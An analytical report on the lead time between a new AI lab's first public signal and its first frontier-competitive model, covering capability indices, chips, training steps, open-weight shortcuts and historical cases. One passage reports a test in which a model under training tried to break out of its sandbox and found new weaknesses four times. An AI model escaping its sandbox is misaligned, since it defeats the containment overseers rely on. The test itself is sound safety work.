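# How much warning new AI labs give before their first competitive model

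## What is a new lab's lead time, and how is it measured?

A frontier AI lab trains general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, at or close to the frontier, which is the best capability publicly known at the time. A new lab leaves public traces before it has a model to show, such as its founders' resignations from their old jobs, a company registration, an investment or an order for chips. The lab's lead time is the time from the earliest of these traces, its first signal, to the public release of its first competitive model, meaning one that comes within a set number of months of the frontier.

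Lead time matters because officials write rules and agreements for the developers that exist at the time, and these may not cover a new lab. Proposals to pace AI development have the same problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with a ban on such research. Twelve of them, including resident auditors and automated code review, apply to organisations that have already declared themselves to the authorities. Another eight are meant to detect or prevent covert projects. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, partly because it needs relatively few chips. Scher's hardest case is a secret state project, though, and a start-up that recruits and raises money openly is much easier to find. Scher expects open-source intelligence, the systematic reading of public material,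 to be of some use in detecting groups that do not hide. A new lab's lead time is the most warning that such reading can give.

### Which labs belong to the cohort

The cohort consists of organisations founded since January 2021 to train their own general-purpose models. It excludes companies that build products on other firms' models and companies that make specialised models, such as those for driving or protein design. It includes labs that set out to train general-purpose models and later gave up, because if the cohort contained only successes, every signal would look like a reliable forecast. A lab that is still working but has no competitive model yet is right-censored, meaning that its lead time is not yet known but must exceed its current age.

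Restarts inside large companies should be counted separately. A technology company sometimes breaks up its AI group and begins again under new leadership, and the resulting model can look like a newcomer's. But the restarted group has chips, data, staff and cash from the first day, and regulators already know its parent. Including restarts would shorten the typical lead time for reasons that do not apply to start-ups. A separate company founded and funded by a rich parent is still a new organisation, so it belongs in the cohort.

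### When the clock starts and when it stops

Six kinds of event could serve as the start:

- A founder's departure from an earlier employer can come before everything else. Taken alone it is weak evidence, since plenty of researchers resign without founding anything, and an observer may learn which kind of departure it was only much later.
- A company filing has an exact date, but founders can register under a name that means nothing to outsiders.
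- A press report of a planned lab often rests on unnamed sources and may describe talks that come to nothing.
- The public launch is the day on which the lab itself announces that it exists. This is the easiest date to establish, and also the one that the founders choose to suit themselves.
- A funding report gives an idea of scale, though the investors may have committed the money months earlier.
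- A chip order or data-centre contract says most about ambition. Scher singles out data centres and chips as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A lab that rents its computing power from a cloud provider may leave no public order at all.

The first signal is the earliest of these traces, dated by the day it became public. If a founder recalls in an interview two years later that work began in the spring, the date does not change, because nobody outside the lab could have acted on that information at the time. A registry entry counts even if no one read it at the time, because it was available to anyone who looked.

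The interval ends when the lab releases its first competitive model. The lab's first model of any kind would be too early an endpoint, since a small model may prove only that the team can train one. The end of training is the most important date for safety, because that is when the capability comes into existence, but labs seldom publish it. A model counts as competitive under the loose test if, on release, it matches what the frontier had reached no more than 12 months earlier. Under the strict test, the limit is 6 months.

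Release here means the day outsiders could first use the model, which can be well after its announcement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. In a case like this, measuring lead time to the announcement instead would make it almost four months shorter.

Lead time alone overstates how much notice anyone had, because the first signal is usually recognizable only in hindsight. The detection lag is the time from the first signal until outside observers treat the lab as a possible frontier developer. The warning time is the lead time minus the detection lag. If the aim is to act before the model exists, the release delay, which is the time from the end of training to public release, must also be subtracted. The lab already has the trained model on its servers during that period.

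### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both tests need a common measure for comparing models. A single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) works poorly because the best models soon score near 100 per cent, after which it no longer separates them, and because two given models often have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI addresses both problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model.

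Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark follows from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model scores about 73 per cent if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and about 88 per cent if it is two units above. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 results at once, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if results from other models connect their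 benchmarks.

Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty does not change the equation's predictions, nor does stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In the scores Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the frontier runs from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

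There is decent evidence that the score captures something real. Ho and colleagues compared it with a different kind of measure from the evaluation organisation METR, which is based on how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. The score accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks with enough data to compare.

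Still, a single overall score cannot capture every ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall scores predict, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score while being very capable in its own domain. A new lab that trained a model only for offensive hacking, for example, could matter a great deal without ever passing either test. Even among general models, the distance to the frontier varies by field. Epoch AI puts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, an average of four months behind closed ones on the general index for the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months on a separate index for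 cyber capabilities.

Training towards the test is a more awkward problem for newcomers, who have a strong incentive to get a good first score. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public data, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private data. If new labs behave like open-weight developers, as many of them are, a date based on public benchmarks could make them look about four months more advanced than they are, which is enough to turn a failure on the strict test into a pass.

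The index also excludes models that the leading labs have trained but not released, so it measures distance only from the public frontier. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the Rosetta Stone paper and employed two of its five authors. Epoch says the index is an independent product to which it holds full rights, and the code is public.

### Counting months behind

The rule takes one subtraction:

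months behind = release date of the new model − date on which the frontier first reached its score

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the same formula with another index. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is a convenient test case because a government body has measured it independently. It was released on 24 April 2026 and has an ECI score of 149.2. The first model to reach that level was GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind. That is within the 12-month limit but not the 6-month one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the model in five domains with a similar statistical method and estimated a gap of about eight months.

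Such close agreement is partly luck, because Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a 90 per cent interval from 147.5 to 151.2. At the bottom of that range, the matching frontier model dates from June 2025 and the distance is ten and a half months. At the top, it dates from November 2025 and the distance is five months. These estimates are rough, since the frontier models' scores are uncertain too. DeepSeek V4 Pro passes the loose test across the whole range, but whether it passes the strict test depends on where in the range its true score lies.

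The choice of index can matter as much. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and puts the model 3.4 months behind. Its ECI score of 152.0 corresponds to that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. GLM-5.2 would therefore pass the strict test only on the Intelligence Index.

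Epoch AI's own comparisons use a looser standard than plain subtraction. In its study of open-weight models, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5 per cent of the refits. This gave the average of four months, whereas requiring the open model's central score to be strictly higher would have given six. In its comparison of Chinese and US models, Epoch AI counted scores within one point as equal and found an average gap of seven months, with a range from 4 to 14.

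The plain subtraction uses central scores without any tolerance, which makes the tests harder to pass. Some labs will therefore qualify with a later model than they would under Epoch's rules. Their lead times will be longer, so the method will overstate how much warning they gave.

The limit is set in dates because a limit in points, though simpler, would require an assumption about how fast the frontier moves, and that speed has not been constant. Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. A model seven points below the frontier is six months behind at the faster rate and fourteen months behind at the slower one. The rates also depend on how the data are divided. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data at April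 2024 and found about 8 points a year before and 15 after. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and none on the fourth, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

A gap measured in time is also more stable than a score when Epoch recomputes the index. Epoch fits all results jointly, so new results shift old scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, had 144.6 points in the data behind Epoch's US–China comparison and 146.5 in the data of September 2026. In both editions, the first frontier model above it is o3, from April 2025, so the gap stayed at seven and a half months even though the score changed. Both dates must come from the same edition.

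Months behind is a less reliable measure for periods when the frontier hardly moved. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score rose by less than four points, while the 90 per cent interval around GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the effect. Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, scored 125.3, just under GPT-4, which puts it almost 15 months behind. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, scored 129.1 and was three months behind. Alibaba probably did not make up a year in one summer, because the frontier had been nearly flat and a small difference in score therefore corresponded to many months. Results for models from 2023 and early 2024 should therefore be given wide margins of error, and labs founded early in the cohort released their first models then.

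### Early models without a score

Some labs' first models have no usable ECI score, because the standard data begin in January 2023 and Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results. Epoch AI has extended the series back to December 2021 but advises caution with anything before 2023.

The fallback is to compare the benchmark results that the lab published at release with those of the leading model at the time. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds on each benchmark, mostly at steps of five percentage points, and records how many months passed between a closed model crossing each threshold and an open model crossing it. If a new model scores 70 per cent on one benchmark nine months after the leading model first did, it is nine months behind on that benchmark. If it is four months behind on a second benchmark, its lag should be reported as four to nine months,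 which passes the loose test but leaves the strict one undecided.

Benchmark results in a launch announcement are weaker evidence than an ECI score, mainly because the developer chooses which ones to publish. Epoch guards against this selection by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Developers also use different prompts and settings, which can change results on the same benchmark. Launch results alone should not be the basis for a claim to have passed the strict test.

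### An invented lab

The following timeline puts the pieces together. The lab and all its dates are invented.

| Date | Event | Months since first signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, year 1 | News of a founder's resignation: the first signal | 0 |
| 1 July, year 1 | Public launch | 4 |
| 1 September, year 1 | Outside observers start to treat the lab as a possible frontier developer | 6 |
| 1 February, year 2 | The lab releases a small model, 16 months behind | 11 |
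| 1 April, year 2 | The frontier first reaches the score that the lab's next model will have | 13 |
| 1 July, year 2 | Training of that next model ends | 16 |
| 1 September, year 2 | The lab releases it | 18 |

The February model fails both tests, so it does not end the lead time. The September model matches the frontier as of 1 April. It is 5 months behind, so it passes the strict test and therefore the loose one. The lead time is 18 months from the first signal, or 14 months from the public launch.

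Observers took six months to see what the lab might become. This detection lag left a warning time of 12 months before the model's release. The lab finished the model two months before releasing it, so anyone who wanted to act before it existed had 10 months.

Most of that margin depends on when observers take the lab seriously. If they had done so on the day it launched, the lag would have been 4 months and the warning 14 months, 12 of them before training ended. If they had waited for the small model in February, they would have had 7 months' warning, 5 of them before training ended.

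A change in the score, by contrast, can change which release ends the lead time. Suppose Epoch refits the index and the date on which the frontier reached the September model's score moves earlier, to 1 February. The model is now 7 months behind. It still passes the loose test, with a lead time of 18 months, but it no longer passes the strict one. If the lab releases a better model on 1 January of year 3 and that model passes, the strict lead time is 22 months, even though the lab's actual progress has not changed.

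## What must a new lab do before it can release a competitive model?

A new lab has to gather a team, raise money, obtain chips, prepare data, train a model in two stages, test it and release it. Some of these steps can happen at the same time, so the lead time is shorter than the sum of their lengths. The lead time is the length of the critical path, the chain in which each step has to wait for the one before. A month's delay to a step on this path postpones the release by a month, but other steps may be able to slip without affecting it.

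### Team and money

Founders usually recruit and raise money at the same time, because investors want to know who will do the work and researchers want to know that somebody will pay for it. Well-known researchers with investors waiting may need only weeks, while others may take most of a year. The calculations below assume two months for the fast case and six for the ordinary one. Outsiders can detect recruiting through resignations and job advertisements, and fundraising through company filings and press reports.

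A lab keeps hiring and raising money through all the later steps, so only the first hires and the first investment are on the critical path. Money is also less of a guarantee of getting chips than it used to be. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports that Indian start-ups often receive free cloud credits on top of their funding and still cannot get chips quickly. Some venture-capital firms now offer access to chips to attract start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A lab with such an investor gets its money and chips in more or less the same negotiation.

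### Chips

A lab cannot make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer, as some simple arithmetic shows:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second on each chip)

Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which Meta's cluster completed in 89 days. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would have taken almost two and a half years, and the model would have been out of date when it finished. A new lab therefore needs a large cluster all at once. It can rent an existing one, order chips and wait for them, or build a data center.

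Renting a cluster is the quickest option, but in 2026 there was often none available. Hindustan Times, citing the consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that the one-year rental price of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, rose 60 per cent in a year. Established suppliers also want multi-year contracts and larger down payments. Arcee, a start-up that makes open models, had arranged to get both capital and computing power from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was delayed. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that lease capacity and resell it face the same difficulties, and that some have started buying chips instead.

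The shortage is uneven, though. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from late 2026, brokers describe AI start-ups that rented too many servers and want to rent out the surplus. A new lab that found such a start-up might get its chips within weeks and leave almost no public trace.

The wait for ordered chips has varied widely. In late 2023, the market researcher Omdia put it at up to 52 weeks for servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that labs train on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. The bank UBS then found that the wait for Nvidia's H100 GPU had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. By February 2024, some buyers were reselling their H100s, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No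 Longer Out of Reach*. The wait later fell to 8–12 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

The wait for chips has since grown again. In October 2026, investors and founders in India told Kawale and Srivastav that deliveries were taking three to four months, and the payments company Juspay had been promised delivery in three to six. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) adds that the main producers of high-bandwidth memory, which these chips need, had already committed their 2026 output. On this evidence, the wait is closer to that of early 2024 than to that of 2023. But these orders are small compared with those for a training cluster. A lab that wants tens of thousands of chips might wait longer, or less time if the manufacturer favours it. Buyers' orders become public mainly through press reports and suppliers'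 announcements.

Building a site is normally the slowest step. The best-known exception is Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. In early September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips online in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and, like xAI, had an interest in reporting a fast build, gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived.

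The start of the 122 days is also unclear. Counting back from early September gives early May, but Fortune reports that xAI chose the site only in June. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) write that xAI built the cluster from scratch, but the investment firm BOND notes that it stands in a former Electrolux factory. According to the encyclopedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*, Musk looked for a vacant building after hearing that a new data centre would take 18 to 24 months. The 122 days are therefore best read as the time xAI took to fit out an existing building, not including any earlier wait for the chips.

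Data centers ordinarily take much longer to build than xAI's Colossus did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, and the one-year figure is xAI's own projection for its next site, Colossus 2. Colossus was faster to build partly because it was smaller, drawing only about 300 megawatts even after xAI expanded it to about 200,000 H100-class chips.

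Construction seems to be getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects and finds that the median build takes five months less than in older forecasting models. SynMax sells satellite monitoring to people who plan such projects. Its figure applies only to sites where work has begun, and it expects about 200 of the nearly 600 projects announced for 2026 to open on time.

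Building a data center leaves more traces than any other step. Epoch AI dates construction from permits and satellite images of cleared land, and by default assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. A lab that builds must also allow for the growth of the largest sites during construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. At that rate, it would quadruple during a 14-month build.

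### Data

The team can prepare data while it waits for chips. It gathers text, code and images, removes duplicates and junk, and pays for material it cannot take from the open web. It also writes practice tasks for the second stage of training, preferably ones a computer can mark. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tripled its stock of such tasks for a single model.

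Preparing training data has no obvious end point, so it tends to take as long as the team has. It seldom causes delays because most of it needs few chips, and people can keep writing tasks while the first stage of training runs. The visible signs of this work are licensing deals with publishers, visits from web crawlers, and advertisements for people to write and grade exercises.

### Pretraining

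In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Pretraining can begin only once the cluster works, and the later steps depend on its result, so its full duration adds to the time before release.

The large runs whose length is public took remarkably similar times. The training runs that Epoch AI lists include six of more than 10²⁵ operations:

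| Model | Developer | Published | Operations | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

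Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as training GPT-4 but slightly less time, because the labs had added chips. Smaller runs vary far more in length, from 30 days for Yi-Lightning, by the Chinese start-up 01.AI, to 180 days for Falcon-180B, by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on a trend fitted to 38 models that were among the five largest of their time. If that trend had continued, a frontier run would last seven to eight months at the end of 2026. The six runs in the table show no such growth, but the newest dates from early 2025. Three months is therefore the best documented figure, though it may be too short for the largest models of 2026.

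There is also a limit beyond which a longer run does not pay. Suppose a lab has fixed its release date. A run that starts T years earlier gets T years of computing, but with chips and methods that are T years old by the end. Its value is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

where g is the yearly rate at which chips and methods improve. The expression is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best T comes to 8.6 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6 to 14 months. Somebody from Epoch AI, commenting under the LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, defends the argument as an upper bound and adds that labs have other things to consider as well.

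Pretraining leaves little for outsiders to see apart from the electricity that the site draws.

### Post-training, testing and release

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant or an agent. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For its coding model SWE-2, Cognition scored attempts with the formula

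R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at a given level of effort. The model is thus rewarded for solving the problem cheaply as well as for solving it.

Cognition's models also provide some of the few public dates for this step. The company starts from Kimi K3, a finished model whose parameters the Chinese lab Moonshot published on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Cognition released SWE-2 on 10 September, 45 days after that publication, and its successor SWE-2.1 on 24 November, 120 days after it. Both intervals include testing and release. The work may have taken longer if Cognition had access to Kimi K3 before 27 July, and its team had already built a model this way before.

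Some testing can take place during post-training. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes a test that Cognition kept running while it trained the model, in which the model tried to break out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment where it worked. The model found new weaknesses four times, and each time an alarm alerted the researchers. The final checks come after training, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. Outsiders may see signs of post-training in job advertisements for specialists, and signs of testing when unnamed models appear on public leaderboards.

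### Adding up the months

| Step | Shortest path (months) | Typical path (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Team and money | 2 | 6 |
| Chips | 1 (renting a free cluster) | 4 (ordering and installing) |
| Data | 0 (alongside other steps) | 0 (alongside other steps) |
| Pretraining | 3 | 3 |
| Post-training, testing and release | 1.5 | 4 |
| Total | 7.5 | 17 |

Every step except data preparation is on the critical path. The figures for team and money and the single month for renting are assumptions, while the other figures are based on the cases above. The shortest path is probably too short for a first attempt, because it assumes that a beginner can match Cognition's pace in post-training and that its first model succeeds. Training another model if the first is not competitive would add at least four and a half months. But a 30-day run like Yi-Lightning's would cut the shortest path to five and a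 half months.

How a lab gets its chips makes the largest difference. A lab that had its chips ready and fitted out a building as fast as Colossus would need 10.5 months instead of 7.5. A year-long wait for chips, as in 2023, would lengthen the typical path from 17 months to 25. A lab that built its own gigawatt site at the ordinary pace would need between 25 and 56 months, though a first model hardly needs that much power.

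These totals run from the day the founders start work. If the first signal came two months later, the lead time on the shortest path would be five and a half months.

### Shortcuts

A lab can skip pretraining by downloading another lab's open weights and doing only the post-training. This cuts three months and most of the data preparation from either path, reducing the shortest to four and a half months. A company that already has staff, money and chips only has to post-train, test and release the model, which took Cognition 45 days for SWE-2.

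Cognition says that its training added five or six points to Kimi K3's scores on many benchmarks. On one version of FrontierCode, a test of code quality, the resulting model, SWE-2, scored 50.0 per cent, against 44.2 for Kimi K3 and 50.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work on a computer's command line, SWE-2 scored 27.3 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Much of SWE-2's strength was already present in Kimi K3. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* had described the unmodified model as approaching the frontier.

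The gains from the second round were much larger, as Cognition's own results show:

| Benchmark (per cent) | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 36.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 91 |

FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, so the first row deserves the most caution. In the second row, SWE-2.1 trails Kimi K3.1, Moonshot's newer version of the base model. The last row matters most for safety. Without any pretraining of its own, a company whose main business is a coding agent took under four months to produce a model that could exploit software flaws almost as well as one of the leading models. These results don't prove that SWE-2.1 would be competitive on a general index.

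Other companies have taken the same route. Deep Cogito retrained a base model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek and claims the result competes with the best open and closed systems, according to The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company"*. A developer can also continue the pretraining before reinforcement learning, which adds knowledge but takes more time and computing. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this sequence for another coding model.

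Open weights also complicate the definition of a competitive model. A new lab that published a slightly improved copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro a few weeks after its release would have passed the loose test, as the original did, without having learned to pretrain a model. Much of the warning in such a case comes from the release of the original weights, which is public but does not indicate who will use them.

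A lab that starts from an open model also leaves fewer signs of its own work. Building on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes, still takes a lot of hardware, but the lab can rent far less than it would need for pretraining. It may also not name the base model. Cognition described the base of its earlier model SWE-1.5 only as a "leading open-source base model". Licences do not do much to force disclosure. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2, as Willison records, requires products to display the model's name only if they have more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Few new labs would reach either figure before their first release.

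Training on another model's outputs, or distillation, saves less time. The lab sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Developers also use the technique in-house. According to Cognition, Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each combination of subject and effort level, then distilled them into Kimi K3. For a new lab, the answers can replace some of the examples that people would otherwise have to write, which shortens data preparation and perhaps post-training. The lab still needs a pretrained model to train on those answers, so distillation alone removes at most a few weeks from the critical path. Distillation combines well with open weights, which can supply that pretrained model. The company that runs the stronger model may notice an unusual volume of requests, but the public can't see them.

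Hiring a whole team in one negotiation, instead of recruiting for months, could save a new lab up to four months, the difference between the two paths in the first row of the table of steps. Colleagues who have trained a large model together will probably also make fewer early mistakes. But hiring a team is expensive and doesn't provide chips. Google paid 2.7 billion dollars in 2024 for the return of a single researcher, Noam Shazeer, who had left to found his own company. Less than two years later, according to Hindustan Times, Google cut the computing power of one of his teams in favour of another project, and he moved to OpenAI. Outsiders can interpret the departure of a group from one employer within a few weeks more easily than a lone resignation. But the group may have planned the new lab before anyone resigned, in which case less of the work remains when outsiders notice the departures.

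## How long did labs founded from 2021 to 2023 take?

Anthropic, Mistral AI, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI started between 2021 and 2023, and each has released a model whose ECI score passes the strict test. They took 15 to 34 months from their first signals, with a median of 20. The median is somewhat longer than the typical path's 17 months, mainly because most of these labs released weaker models first. Inflection AI, founded in the same period, lost most of its staff to Microsoft, and none of its models has an ECI score.

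### The starting dates

| Lab | First signal | Public launch | First model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 December 2020, founders' departure from OpenAI | 28 May 2021 | Claude, 14 March 2023 |
| Inflection AI | March 2022, public launch | March 2022 | Inflection-1, in the chatbot Pi, May 2023 |
| xAI | 9 March 2023, company formation in Nevada | 12 July 2023 | Grok-1, 4 November 2023 |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023, company formation | October 2023 at the latest | The model behind the chatbot Kimi, October 2023 |
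| Mistral AI | April 2023, company formation | June 2023 | Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023 |
| DeepSeek | April 2023, announcement by its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer | April 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, 2 November 2023 |

Anthropic's start is the best documented. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving and planning a new project with a handful of colleagues. OpenAI's employees had heard he was leaving earlier that month, but outsiders had not. Five months later, Anthropic (2021) introduced the new company and announced a $124 million investment.

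The xAI dates come from a secondary source, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI*. The starting dates for the other four labs are the months usually given, and each could be off by a month or so. Moonshot's public launch is the hardest to date because people may have known of the company before its chatbot appeared.

Three more Chinese labs founded in these years, MiniMax, 01.AI and StepFun, are missing because their ECI scores cover too little of their history. Epoch AI has no score for any StepFun model. Its first MiniMax score is for a model from February 2026, long after the company began releasing models, and its last 01.AI score is for a model from March 2024.

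### The gap below GPT-4

The frontier jumped in March 2023, which distorts the months-behind figures for models released soon afterwards. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2. The best available stand-in for OpenAI's previous generation is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 113.0. Any model that scores between the two gets the same reference date, 14 March 2023, whether it almost equals GPT-4 or barely beats GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every such model released in the following 12 months passes the loose test.

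Plain subtraction is generous to models like 01.AI's Yi-34B, which came out in November 2023 with a score of 117.0. It puts Yi-34B less than eight months behind, even though the model scored nine points below GPT-4, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models.

Mistral's early models have the same problem. Mistral 7B scored 111.8, slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the standard data omit the 2022 models needed to date that score. Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, scored 118.0, which is inside the gap and so passes the loose test, but its 90 per cent interval extends below GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. Mistral Large, from February 2024, is the company's first model whose whole interval lies inside the gap, and it passed with 17 days to spare. Using Mistral Large instead of Mixtral lengthens Mistral's lead time under the loose test from 8 months to 10.

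Replacing the jump with a straight line is one way to check these results. Epoch AI fits such a line to the non-reasoning models that were the best when they were released. Extended backwards, it reaches Mixtral's score in about June 2022 and Mistral Large's in about November 2022. Mixtral would then be 18 months behind and Mistral Large 15, so both would fail the loose test. Claude 2, Anthropic's model of July 2023, would be ten and a half months behind instead of four.

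The straight line is probably a fairer guide to how good these models were, but it shows gradual progress that did not happen. The public could not use anything like GPT-4 in 2022. Epoch AI also marks the part of the line before March 2023 as outside the fitted range. The results below therefore use plain subtraction, and passes from inside the gap should carry less weight.

### The lead times

The following table gives each lab's first scored model to pass each test. Inflection-2 has no score and is included only as a possible pass.

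| Lab | Test | Model and release | ECI score | Months behind | Months from first signal | Months from public launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Loose | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 118.0 | 8.9 | 8 | 6 |
| Mistral AI | Strict | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 127.5 | 3.5 | 15 | 13 |
| xAI | Both | Grok-2, August 2024 | 130.8 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | Both | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 | 20 | 20 |
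| Moonshot AI | Loose | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 140.6 | 6.8 | 28 | 21 |
| Moonshot AI | Strict | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 34 | 27 |
| Anthropic | Both | Claude 2, July 2023 | 119.5 | 3.9 | 30 | 25 |
| Inflection AI | Loose, unconfirmed | Inflection-2, November 2023 | none | about 8 | 20 | 20 |

Claude 2 and Mixtral passed the test with scores below GPT-4's but within the allowed gap. A simple alternative is to date each lab's first model that scored at least as high as GPT-4. For Anthropic that was Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI dates to 29 February 2024, 38 months after the first signal. It scored 126.5, a third of a point above the previous frontier. Anthropic claimed that it outperformed GPT-4 on various benchmarks, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*, and Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, calls it the most capable public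 system of its time by some measures. The other four labs' first scored models at GPT-4's level were Mistral Large 2, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

| Endpoint | Range from first signal (months) | Median | Range from public launch (months) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of any kind, six labs | 5–26 | 7.5 | 0–22 | 5.5 |
| Loose test, five labs with scores | 8–30 | 20 | 6–25 | 20 |
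| Strict test, five labs with scores | 15–34 | 20 | 13–27 | 20 |
| First model at GPT-4's level, five labs with scores | 15–38 | 20 | 13–33 | 20 |

The steady median of 20 months depends on one lab, DeepSeek, which has the middle value of the five in all six cases. DeepSeek's value is the same from either starting point because High-Flyer's announcement was both the first signal and the public launch. A different date for DeepSeek alone could move the median by several months.

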